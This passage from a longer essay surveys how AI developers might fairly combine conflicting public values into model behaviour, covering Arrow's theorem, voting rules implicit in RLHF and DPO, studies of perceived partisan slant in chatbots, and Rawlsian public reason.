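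People who take part in these exercises tend to approve of them. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), 75% of participants in online discussions of AI policy tended to trust the process, and 79% believed that the organisers would use their contributions appropriately. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) compared a new method of collecting people's values with a rerun of the Polis exercise. Participants trusted the new method more and were more likely to feel that their contributions captured what they cared about. But all these people had chosen to take part, and they rated the process or its written results rather than a finished model.

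An experiment on policy decisions suggests that people can accept an outcome they did not want. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy issue and a chart shows them alongside the predicted support for each policy. All 181 participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who explored the chart considered the decisions more legitimate. So it may help for a developer to publish people's reasons as well as their votes. But the decisions were not about AI's values, and chatbot users may never look at how the public shaped the chatbot.

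Research on national constitutions comes closer to the situation of people who were not consulted. *Fair Process Matters* found that personally taking part in drafting a constitution had little effect on whether people supported it. Signs that the process had been fair did raise support, and the paper concludes that public participation can raise support even if it barely changes the text. If the same is true of AI, a consultation could increase support among many more people than take part in it.

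Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people think an AI model is fairer when they know the public helped write its rules. A researcher could give two random groups the same chatbot, tell only one group that the public had helped write its rules, and compare how fair each group thought it was. The groups should include people whose side lost the vote on the rules, since they have the most reason to object. The result would show whether people accept the model, but not whether it deserves to be accepted. If the appearance of a fair process is enough to win acceptance, a developer could make its model more widely accepted by publicising a consultation that had changed nothing.

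## Can conflicting values be combined fairly into one set of rules?

After consulting the public, a developer knows how different people rank the possible answers to a question. It then needs an aggregation rule to combine those rankings into one default answer. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use this theory when deciding whose feedback to train on and how to combine it.

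### A vote without a winner

Majority voting cannot always settle a conflict between values, because sometimes no option has a stable majority. Suppose three groups of equal size disagree about how a chatbot should answer questions about a religious dispute. The chatbot could set out both sides (X), decline to answer (Y), or give the view most common in the user's country (Z).

- Group 1 ranks X over Y over Z. Its members want open debate, and prefer silence to hearing only the local view.
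- Group 2 ranks Y over Z over X. Its members want the model to keep out of religion, and least of all want it to air both sides.
- Group 3 ranks Z over X over Y. Its members want the local view, and would rather share the space than get no answer.

Groups 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, so X beats Y by two to one. Y beats Z and Z beats X by the same margin. Whichever option the developer picks, two thirds of the people would prefer a particular alternative. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox.

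Voting in rounds only conceals the problem, because whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. If people first choose between X and Y, X wins and then loses to Z. If they start with Y and Z, the final winner is X, and if they start with Z and X, it is Y.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, cycles become more likely as the number of possible answers grows. The proof divides the answers into separate sets of three, each with a fixed minimum chance of containing a cycle. A chatbot has a practically unlimited number of possible answers, though real preferences may be more orderly than the proof assumes.

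### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other ways of combining rankings have problems too. He asked for a method that meets several conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out. In plain words, they are:

- The method works whatever rankings people hold.
- It always puts the options in order, and never produces a cycle.
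- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- Whether A ranks above B depends only on how people compare A with B, and not on what they think of C.
- No single person always gets their way.

Arrow showed that no method of combining people's rankings can meet all five of his conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Most other voting rules give up the condition that the group's ranking of A and B should not depend on how people rank C. These rules can then produce different results from the same votes, as Conitzer and colleagues illustrate with an example of 23 voters.

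| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three respectable voting rules produce three different winners from the same votes. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options head to head. The results form a cycle, and the rule drops the narrowest majority, which makes B the winner.

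Arrow's theorem therefore shows that no method can turn every possible set of rankings into one fair ranking, if fairness means meeting all five conditions. It does not show that every compromise is unfair, and there are several ways to avoid its result.

One option is to ask people for ratings, which Arrow's framework does not use. Ratings can show how strongly people feel, but only if everyone means roughly the same thing by a 0.8. Otherwise, a person who rates everything 0 or 1 has more influence than one who stays between 0.4 and 0.6.

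Majority voting also avoids cycles when the options can be placed along a line, such as from the strictest rule on violent fiction to the loosest, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. With three options on such a line, nobody ranks the middle one last. In the religious example, every option is somebody's last choice, so the options cannot be arranged this way. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau, 2025) includes this point as an exercise.

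A developer could also choose answers by lottery. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes maximal lotteries, which set the probability of each answer so that no other lottery would beat the chosen one in a majority vote, on average. In the religious example, each option gets a probability of one third. That treats the groups equally, but two people who ask the same question can get opposite treatment, which is hard to reconcile with consistency across languages.

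Finally, the developer could use different voting rules for different topics, giving up whichever condition matters least for each. It might require near-unanimity for rules that users cannot change and a simple majority for matters of style. But somebody has to sort the topics, and groups could dispute how they are sorted too.

### The average or the worse-off group?

Even with perfect ratings, people can disagree about what to do with them. Suppose a question has two possible answers, P and Q. Sixty percent of people rate P at 1.0 and Q at 0.65, while the other 40% rate P at 0.2 and Q at 0.6.

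The average rating is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 for P and 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.63 for Q. A developer that wants the highest average satisfaction chooses P, while one that wants to protect the worse-off group chooses Q, because the lowest group rating is 0.6 under Q and 0.2 under P.

Supporters of P can say that 60% of the people lose 0.35 each under Q, while only 40% lose 0.4 each under P. Supporters of Q can say that a model used by everyone should not leave a large minority with an answer it can hardly stand. Neither side is mistaken about the facts. Choosing between the two rules is a value judgement, and each group has an interest in the rule that produces its preferred answer.

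### The voting rule inside ordinary training

Developers who train models on human ratings already use a rule for combining raters' preferences, usually without saying so. A network learns to predict raters' choices by giving each answer a score. In the standard formula, if two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a rater prefers the first is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). The formula doesn't include who the rater is, so it treats two groups that firmly disagree the same as one person who cannot decide.

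Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this method ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means the average probability that an answer beats the others. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the scores fit the data as closely as possible, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the order of the scores matches the order of the real win rates. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics back to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo.

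If P and Q are the only answers, P wins because 60% of raters prefer it. The strength of their preference makes no difference. If the majority rated Q at 0.95 instead of 0.65, Q's average would rise to 0.81, well above P's 0.68, but raters would make the same choices, so training would still favour P.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example with higher stakes. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who prefer not to read about Pell Grants (aid for low-income students). The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

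The Borda count doesn't always side with the majority, though. Suppose the raters also see a near-copy of Q that everyone likes slightly less. P beats each version of Q 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. Q beats P 40% of the time and its copy 100% of the time, for an average of 70%. Q now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about P or Q. Arrow's condition about third options was meant to prevent this kind of result.

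Near-copies are common in practice because models often word the same answer in several ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that have many similar ones, but the developer has to decide what counts as similar.

Real training also departs from the Borda count in several ways. Many developers first take a majority vote among the raters of each pair of answers and train on the result. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. P would win again under this rule because it beats both versions of Q. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that developers can choose other voting rules by changing the formula that training minimises.

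A real scoring network also uses the same internal numbers for every answer, so it cannot adjust each score separately. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), even with the best possible training, a simple network of this kind can score one answer above another that every rater prefers.

Direct preference optimisation skips the separate scores, and people often describe it as equivalent to the Borda count. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) found that, unlike with the Borda count, a new voter who ranks an answer first can make the model less likely to give it. This can happen because the voter also ranks the remaining answers, which can lift a rival that the model already favoured.

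In real cases from OpenAI's CoVal dataset, a voter's support for an answer made that answer less likely. In one, adding a voter who ranked an answer first cut its probability from 87% to 27%. Most of the dataset's 1,399 sets of rankings were not sensitive to a single voter. Among those that were, about 14% to 20% showed this effect at the usual training setting. Most of the changes were much smaller, but a voter would reasonably expect support for an answer never to count against it.

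Some of the trouble comes from asking people only which of two answers they prefer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average satisfaction a developer can lose this way. Suppose each person compares one pair of answers and would choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. For some populations, no training method can then guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average satisfaction.

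Nash learning from human feedback, a method based on maximal lotteries, comes as close to this limit as possible. When people's choices are very consistent, the worst case for ordinary training is at least about twice as bad as for Nash learning. But Holliday and colleagues found that the result of the lottery method can depend on the order of training. In one case, the model almost always gave the same answer, but which answer it gave depended on which half of the voters it learned from first.

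More informative feedback would help. With only one comparison per person, a developer cannot distinguish a population that hardly cares from one split between two passionate camps. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough in some mathematical models. The developer could then choose to protect the worse-off group.

### Rules that protect minorities

A rule that gives priority to the worst-off group would choose Q. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists a training method of this type, MaxMin-RLHF, among those that make the aggregation rule more explicit. Because such a rule ignores group size, it would still choose Q if the minority were 1% of the population, even though P's average would then be 0.99 and Q's 0.65. The developer would also have to decide which groups to recognise, since almost any answer is intolerable to some small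 group.

Such a rule also rewards exaggeration, because a group that mildly dislikes an answer can rate it zero and count as the worst-off. Averages have a similar weakness. Conitzer and colleagues imagine two people who rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third who thinks it deserves a 3. The third person can pull the average down from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. The median, or middle rating, would stay at 6, but every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives people a reason to misreport their preferences.

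Proportional representation gives each group influence according to its size. When a reply can contain several views, a voting rule could pick three answers that together represent the voters, and the model could combine them. The same idea can apply to written principles. *Beyond Preferences* groups people's statements in a way that keeps smaller sets of values from being absorbed into larger ones.

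Groups can also be given the power to block options in proportion to their size. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, propose that a group with 40% of the voters can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and all prefer more than 60% of the options to it. With ten options, the group can block the three it likes least. With only P and Q, it can block neither, since Q is only half of the options. Adding the near-copy of Q would mean the minority prefers two thirds of the options to P and can block it, so the outcome under this rule also depends on who writes the list.

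A stricter approach requires support from opposed groups. Huang and colleagues did this by multiplying agreement rates. Similarly, multiplying the two groups' ratings would select Q.

| Rule | P | Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 60% | 40% | P |
| Average rating | 0.68 | 0.63 | P |
| Borda count, with a near-copy of Q | 60% | 70% | Q |
| Rating by the worse-off group | 0.20 | 0.60 | Q |
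| Product of the two groups' ratings | 0.20 | 0.39 | Q |

Requiring support from both sides works well when a good compromise exists. When it doesn't, the developer has to drop the question or accept an answer that few people like. Each side also gains a veto, which it can use to keep a default that already suits it. Maximum equal approval also seeks support from both sides, but it compares the available answers instead of requiring a minimum level of support.

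Deliberation might produce a better compromise than any of the original options. Halpern and colleagues mention the Habermas machine (Tessler et al., 2024). Members of a small group write down their opinions, and a language model drafts statements that the whole group might endorse. The members criticise the leading draft, and the model revises it. Even without producing agreement, discussion could make voting easier if it leads people to place the options along the same spectrum.

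When an AI drafts the statements, a group still needs a rule for combining its members' preferences. The Habermas machine, for example, predicts how each member would rank the drafts and uses a voting method to choose among them. A group may also endorse a statement because it is vague, and then disagree about what the model should do in a particular case.

### Who gets a vote?

None of these rules determines who gets to vote. In ordinary training, only the raters do. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) would include everyone the system affects, which is often the general public. Conitzer and colleagues add that small children and animals might need representatives.

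Changing who votes can reverse the result. Suppose everyone in the minority uses the chatbot but only half of the majority does. If only users vote, the former majority has 3/7 of the votes. The average is then 0.54 for P and 0.62 for Q, so Q wins.

Counting countries equally can have the same effect. Suppose the 60% majority all live in one large country, and the minority live in two smaller ones, each with 20% of the people. If every person counts equally, P wins by 0.68 to 0.63. If every country counts equally, the large country has a third of the weight, and Q wins by 0.62 to 0.47. If the large country then split into three, its people would have three-fifths of the weight and P would win again, although nobody's opinion had changed.

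India has more than 3,000 times as many people as Iceland, so giving each country an equal vote would make one Icelander count for thousands of Indians. If each person had an equal vote instead, Icelanders would have almost no say, even over how a model describes Iceland. Giving more weight to the people most affected seems a sensible compromise when those people agree, but not when they are on opposite sides. Russians and Ukrainians both have a stake in what a model says about Crimea, but there are over three times as many Russians, so they could outvote Ukrainians if each person's vote counted equally.

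Bachmann and colleagues think that groups might deserve different weights at different stages of development, and that the weights should be decided democratically, perhaps by a council with expert advisers. This would be fairer than leaving the decision to a company, but choosing the council's members would again raise the question of whose votes count.

### The case for choosing a rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues know these difficulties but still want developers to use social choice theory. They mainly argue that ordinary training already combines conflicting preferences, but in an opaque and sometimes flawed way. Without the theory, developers would still make value judgements, and those judgements would be harder to notice. They also answer the worry that diverse feedback will make a model inconsistent, arguing that the theory explains when inconsistency arises and provides tools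 for preventing it.

They also suggest how to make the rule explicit. Instead of asking one rater to rank the answers to a question, a developer could ask a jury, combine the jurors' rankings with a published voting rule, and train on the result. Alternatively, the developer could train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then use it to simulate a vote by a representative population, including people whom the raters under-represent. Critics could at least see which rule the developer had used and work out who would have won under another. However, the simulation depends on accurate predictions, and these are likely to be worst for people who gave little feedback.

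Conitzer and colleagues expect an open process to be fairer, catch more factual errors and win broader support. Their argument about fairness is strong where the current method has a defect nobody would defend, such as overriding a unanimous preference. It is weaker for choices like the one between P and Q, because each group can use the theory to predict what a rule will do but not to determine which rule is right. Their prediction of broader support is plausible but untested.

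Another objection, raised in *Position* (2026), is that even a legitimate process can produce bad rules, since majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms. The paper supports public consultation but argues that some basic norms should be protected from it, so that a model would not state a falsehood even if a law required it to. National constitutions protect some norms from majority vote in a similar way. This would spare minorities the worst outcomes, but people who disagree about values will also disagree about which norms to protect.

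## Do people who disagree with each other approve of the same AI answers?

Developers can learn which answers people would support by showing them the answers and asking. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models, hid the models' names, and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs for political slant. Across 180,126 judgements, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favour Democratic views, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

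Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven of the eight. One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. The answer from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba supported abolition and left out victims' families and deterrence, and people saw it as left-leaning. A Google model's answer included strong arguments for both sides and a statement that there was no consensus, and people saw it as neutral.

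The researchers also tried telling the models to be neutral. People then saw less slant, especially if they were Republicans, and were more willing to use the models. So a developer can reduce perceived slant without retraining the model.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a second round with the major models available in late summer 2025. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they scored as unslanted higher in quality than answers that leaned their way. Hall takes this as a sign that Americans don't want an AI that repeats their own views. But readers may call an answer unslanted because they like it, as users of flattering chatbots did. The experiment with neutral instructions is better evidence because the researchers decided which models to make neutral.

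Hall also found that models' judgements of slant often differ from Americans' judgements. That is a problem for the tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, which both use models as graders.

But a lack of slant is not enough to win approval, since a refusal to answer may favor neither side and still annoy everyone. Stray and colleagues therefore measured approval directly, and grouped people by their position on each issue instead of by party.

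### How to find the answer with maximum equal approval

Suppose two sides disagree about an issue. For any answer *y*, let s₁(y) be its average approval score from the first side and s₂(y) its score from the second. The first step is to discard every answer that another answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier, P:

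P = all answers y for which no other answer y′ has s₁(y′) ≥ s₁(y) and s₂(y′) ≥ s₂(y), with at least one of the two strictly greater

The second step is to choose the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two scores:

y* = the y in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Suppose answer A scores 0.3 with both sides, B scores 0.7 with the first side and 0.6 with the second, and C scores 0.8 with the first and 0.4 with the second. A has no gap between its scores, but it is ruled out because both sides prefer B. B and C are both on the frontier because each is one side's favourite. B is chosen because its gap is 0.1, while C's is 0.4.

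On the frontier, one side's score can rise only if the other's falls. If developers could vary answers finely enough, the two scores, s₁ and s₂, would therefore be equal at exactly one point between the two sides' favourite answers. Moving along the frontier in either direction from that point would lower one side's score, so the point also gives the less satisfied side the highest score it can get. With only a few answers to choose from, there may be no exact tie, and the answer with the smallest gap between the scores may differ from the one that is best for the less satisfied side. In the study, it made little difference which of these two rules was used to choose the answer.

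The standard gives the two sides equal influence, even if one has 10% of the population and the other has 90%. Stray and colleagues regard this as a protection for minorities.

### What 7,434 Americans approved of

Stray and colleagues chose 20 American controversies about values, such as gun control, school vouchers and taxes on the wealthy. For each they collected ten questions, nearly all adapted from posts on the discussion site Reddit. Two of the ten were neutral, and the others leaned mildly or strongly towards one side. Five models answered all 200 questions in their normal way. For each question, GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short paragraph per side and a sentence acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. There were 1,600 answers in total.

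The 7,434 participants each received four issues. For each one, they stated their position, read one answer without knowing which model had written it, and rated the answer on seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". The 208,152 ratings are public in a dataset called PARETO.

The researchers converted the approval ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The first two columns of scores below are averages over the 20 issues. "Conservative side" means people who took the more conservative position on a given issue, whatever they thought about the others.

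| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Written for the conservative side (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Written for the liberal side (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

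Four of the five defaults did better with the liberal side, and GPT's had the largest gap. Grok's default was as even as the balanced answer, but both sides liked it less, which is why the Pareto frontier matters. Its evenness was also partly an illusion. Grok pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation, and these opposite leans cancelled out in the average. (In Hall's second round, an earlier Grok had come out as the most left-wing model of all, so rankings like these date quickly.)

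On average, each side's approval of a balanced answer was 0.06 points, or about 8%, lower than its approval of an answer written for its own side. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion (26% among conservatives) and moving money from the police to social services (14% among liberals). Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

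Still, every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech reached 0.70 with both. These scores are average ratings, not the percentage of people who approved. Neither agreeing nor disagreeing counts as 0.5 and agreeing counts as 0.75, so 0.60 is only mildly favourable, and even the balanced answer's average is slightly below "agree".

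### What is left of the claim that agreement is impossible?

Altman and LeCun predicted that no system would seem unbiased to everyone. The study supports their prediction if "everyone" means every individual. Averaged over all seven statements, 4% of the ratings of balanced answers were 0.25 or lower, so some people clearly disliked even those. But 42% were 0.75 or higher, and ratings of 0.25 or lower were much more common for one-sided answers, at 14%.

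On most of these issues, groups that wanted opposite policies did not want opposite answers from a chatbot. Opponents and supporters of stricter gun laws, for example, can approve of the same text while still disagreeing about guns, so a developer does not have to settle the argument to please both sides.

The evidence is weaker on whether people would keep using a balanced model. Nobody in the study saw a balanced answer next to one that took their side, so the 8% difference is between separate groups of readers. Someone who could choose between the two might be more tempted by the one that agrees with them. The participants were also reading answers to other people's questions. Approval was lower when those questions were politically charged, and a user who has just asked an angry question may be harder to please than a stranger reading the exchange. Reading one answer per issue also provides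 little evidence of what people would think after months of use.

People rated answers written for their own side as about as fair as balanced ones, with a difference of at most 2% on average. Balancing an answer therefore barely changed how fair it seemed to them. But the result also makes approval harder to use as a measure of bias, because people hardly marked an answer down for favouring their side.

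The study also gave every issue exactly two sides. On abortion, it grouped people who would allow it in all cases with people who would allow it in most. With more sides, each additional paragraph might please one group and irritate another, and the answer would get longer. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing a fixed number of positions so that every sufficiently like-minded group above a certain size has one. With three positions, the threshold would be a third of the population. A movement with 10% support would not be guaranteed a position, and its members would have an obvious reason to complain.

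### Why opponents can each see the same coverage as hostile

Research on news gave reason to expect worse results. In 1982, militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Chatilla refugee camps in Beirut, and people argued bitterly over how much Israel was to blame. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American television news about the massacre. The students rated its bias from 1 (strongly against Israel) to 9 (strongly in Israel's favour), with 5 as fair. The average rating was 2.9 among pro-Israeli students, 6.7 among pro-Arab students, and 3.8 among students with mixed or neutral feelings.

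This tendency of committed opponents to see the same coverage as biased against their own side is now called the hostile media effect. Vallone and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that the two groups agree about what a report contains but compare it with different beliefs about the truth. If you are sure that nearly all the evidence favours your side, a report that gives both sides equal time will look slanted.

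The other explanation is that they notice or remember different things. Pro-Israeli students thought that 16% of the references to Israel had been favourable and 57% unfavourable. Pro-Arab students, who had watched the same tape, thought that 42% had been favourable and 26% unfavourable. In both groups, the students who considered themselves better informed about the crisis saw more bias.

So far, AI seems to produce at most a weak version of this effect. In the full version, Democrats would see the models as slanted to the right and Republicans would see them as slanted to the left. Westwood and colleagues found that the parties mostly agreed on the direction of the slant but disagreed about its size. That may be because the answers did lean left, and the effect is easiest to detect when coverage is roughly even. The balanced answers in Stray and colleagues' study are therefore a better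 test, and the two sides gave them nearly identical scores.

The participants in Stray and colleagues' study may not have cared enough for the effect to appear, though. Everyone had to pick a side, so someone with a faint preference on carbon taxes counted the same as an activist. Vallone and colleagues had recruited members of pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations. They had earlier asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to judge articles after the 1980 election, but few still felt strongly about the election, and there was no general tendency to see hostile bias. The reactions to abortion and school vouchers suggest that committed people may respond to AI much as they do to the news.

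AI may also benefit from a reputation for having no side, though it can lose that reputation. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, an experiment on political news, found that people trusted human journalists more than AI ones but saw the AI ones as less biased.

### What happens when people hear that a model is biased

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants discussed the belief with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) in three short exchanges. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

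Before the conversation, some Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and some Democrats read that it leaned right. A stronger version of the warning added true facts about Sam Altman. Republicans learned that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photograph of him with the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

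Without a warning, people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 with the milder warning and by 0.86 with the stronger one, 28% less than with no warning. The stronger warning also reduced the share of people who completely gave up the belief from 34.4% to 22.1%. A message saying only that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts made no clear difference, so people apparently reacted to the idea that the model was against them rather than to the idea that it was imperfect.

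People who read the stronger warning wrote and argued more, although DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that they might stop paying attention. These readers also trusted AI chatbots slightly less afterwards and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

The model and its instructions were the same for everyone, so the warnings must have worked by changing how people saw it. Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them, but the warnings raised suspicion in both parties until the difference was no longer statistically significant. A rival or a politician could therefore make the same model look hostile to two opposing camps using only accurate facts about its maker. However, the warnings left most of the model's persuasive effect intact, and the study tested only one short conversation in which the model was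 openly trying to change people's minds.

This matters for the approval scores because both Westwood's team and Stray and colleagues hid the models' names, so their results measure what people think of the text. People who distrust Elon Musk or Sam Altman might score the same text lower if they knew whose model wrote it.

### Do the American results hold elsewhere?

This question is hard to answer because studies of how people outside the United States perceive political bias in AI are very hard to find. The few that come close mostly measure something else. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked five models for advice on Japan's 2026 election on behalf of 36,300 invented voters. For voters with left-leaning views, all five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party. However, no Japanese voters judged whether the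 advice was biased. Miyazaki and Hall say that relatively little is known about such advice outside the United States.

*Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026), a study from China, describes an experiment on whether the hostile media effect extends to chatbots. Either a foreign or a Chinese AI corrected false claims about climate change that had a geopolitical angle. The experiment bears on how people see another country's AI, but not on whether opposing camps would approve of the same answer.

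The other study, Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, is based on interviews. One graduate student used the Chinese model DeepSeek because she worried that ChatGPT might pass her data to the American government. But she trusted ChatGPT more for complaining about her university, because the Chinese government would not find out. Her trust depended on who could see what she wrote, which a rating of an anonymous answer cannot measure.

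Existing international data can't fill the gap either. The Community Alignment dataset covers five countries, but Stray and colleagues note that it contains no political requests. They would like others to repeat their study abroad. The method should transfer, since it needs only a divisive question and a way to ask both sides what they think of the answers.

These results may transfer less well to disputes between countries. Americans on both sides of the gun debate read the same English text, and most are used to hearing from the other side. A Russian and a Ukrainian would probably read about Crimea in different languages and in the middle of a war. Each might react to a paragraph arguing the other side's case the way American conservatives did on abortion, or more strongly.

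## Do groups have good reason to accept a model whose answers they dislike?

A Russian who dislikes a chatbot's paragraph on Ukraine's claim to Crimea may still have good reason to accept the chatbot, just as people often accept a ruling against them from a court they consider fair. The reason could be that the model follows principles their group shares, that the model's principles were chosen through a fair procedure, or that the answer is true. Approval scores measure only reactions, so they cannot show whether such a reason exists.

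One of these can hold without the others. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a comic sketch that mocks a prophet, and the chatbot writes it. A devout believer may share the developer's principles, that people should be free to speak and that nobody should be degraded for their faith, and still think the chatbot weighed them wrongly. If a fair worldwide vote had favoured allowing such sketches, the believer would have some reason to put up with the result. But the vote would not make mocking the prophet right if it really is a grave wrong.

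### Principles that rival groups share

John Rawls developed the best-known account of shared principles to explain how a state can make laws for citizens who disagree about religion and morality. He thought this disagreement was permanent, and that prejudice and stupidity could not fully explain it. He pointed out that evidence is often complex, concepts are vague, and people's experience affects how they weigh one value against another (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Public Reason*).

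Rawls's solution was an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same political principles for different reasons, without having to convert one another. A Catholic might support freedom of worship because he believes faith must be freely given, and an atheist because he thinks the state should have no say in what people believe.

Rawls also wanted officials to use what he called public reason, which means justifying fundamental laws with reasons that other citizens, as free and equal people, might reasonably accept (*The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, 1997). He gives the example of the theologian Michael Servetus, who could understand why John Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake but could not reasonably be expected to accept the reason.

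Rawls limited this requirement to judges, officials and candidates for office, and expressly excluded "media of any kind". Fisher and colleagues, however, think that the principles behind state neutrality also apply to private actors such as AI developers. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that AI systems need a public justification when they help shape a society's basic institutions. His argument would plausibly cover a system that advises courts on parole. A chatbot that explains the abortion debate to one user is more like a newspaper, although a chatbot can have hundreds of millions of daily users, more than any newspaper has readers.

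If Rawls's idea does apply to chatbots, the argument has four steps:

1. People disagree about values, and evidence and argument will not end the disagreement.
2. A powerful AI system built on one group's whole morality would therefore impose that morality on the others.
3. The groups nevertheless share some principles, each for its own reasons.
4. If a model follows those principles, every group has good reason to accept it, even when it dislikes an answer.

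Human rights are the usual candidate for the shared principles. Scholars have found support for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, and majorities in all four countries in Meta's 2023 forum wanted chatbots to respect them. But the rights with the widest support, such as protection from violence, mostly forbid things and give a chatbot little guidance. Rights to goods such as health care would offer more, but fewer people accept them. And since human rights mainly govern how states treat people, a developer has to work out what they require of a chatbot.

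The last step of the argument is the weakest, because people who share principles can still disagree about what to do when the principles conflict, as they do over the comic sketch. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the people who rate a model's answers to judges, who also must apply abstract rules that conflict. A rater who prefers one answer puts some principles ahead of others. The believer agreed to the principles but not to that order. The paper warns that such a process can create a false sense of ethical compliance, which it calls "alignment-washing".

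Rawls expected citizens to rank the same values differently. In his account, they settle these disagreements by voting, and the majority's law binds the minority if everyone has relied on reasons that others could accept. So even for Rawls, the losing side needs a reason to respect the procedure as well as shared principles.

### Principles from a fair procedure

Developers often say that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, object that this formula gives too little guidance when a model has to deal with several parties at once. It also fails to justify the model's behaviour to the people it affects, who have different beliefs about value. They propose that models should follow principles that come from a fair process. Their argument runs roughly like this:

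1. A model's behaviour affects many people, who have competing claims on it.
2. Developers owe those people a justification for how the model behaves.
3. No single moral doctrine can provide one, because the people disagree about values.
4. A process that treats everyone's claims fairly can provide one, even to people who dislike the result.
5. Models should therefore follow the principles that such a process produces.

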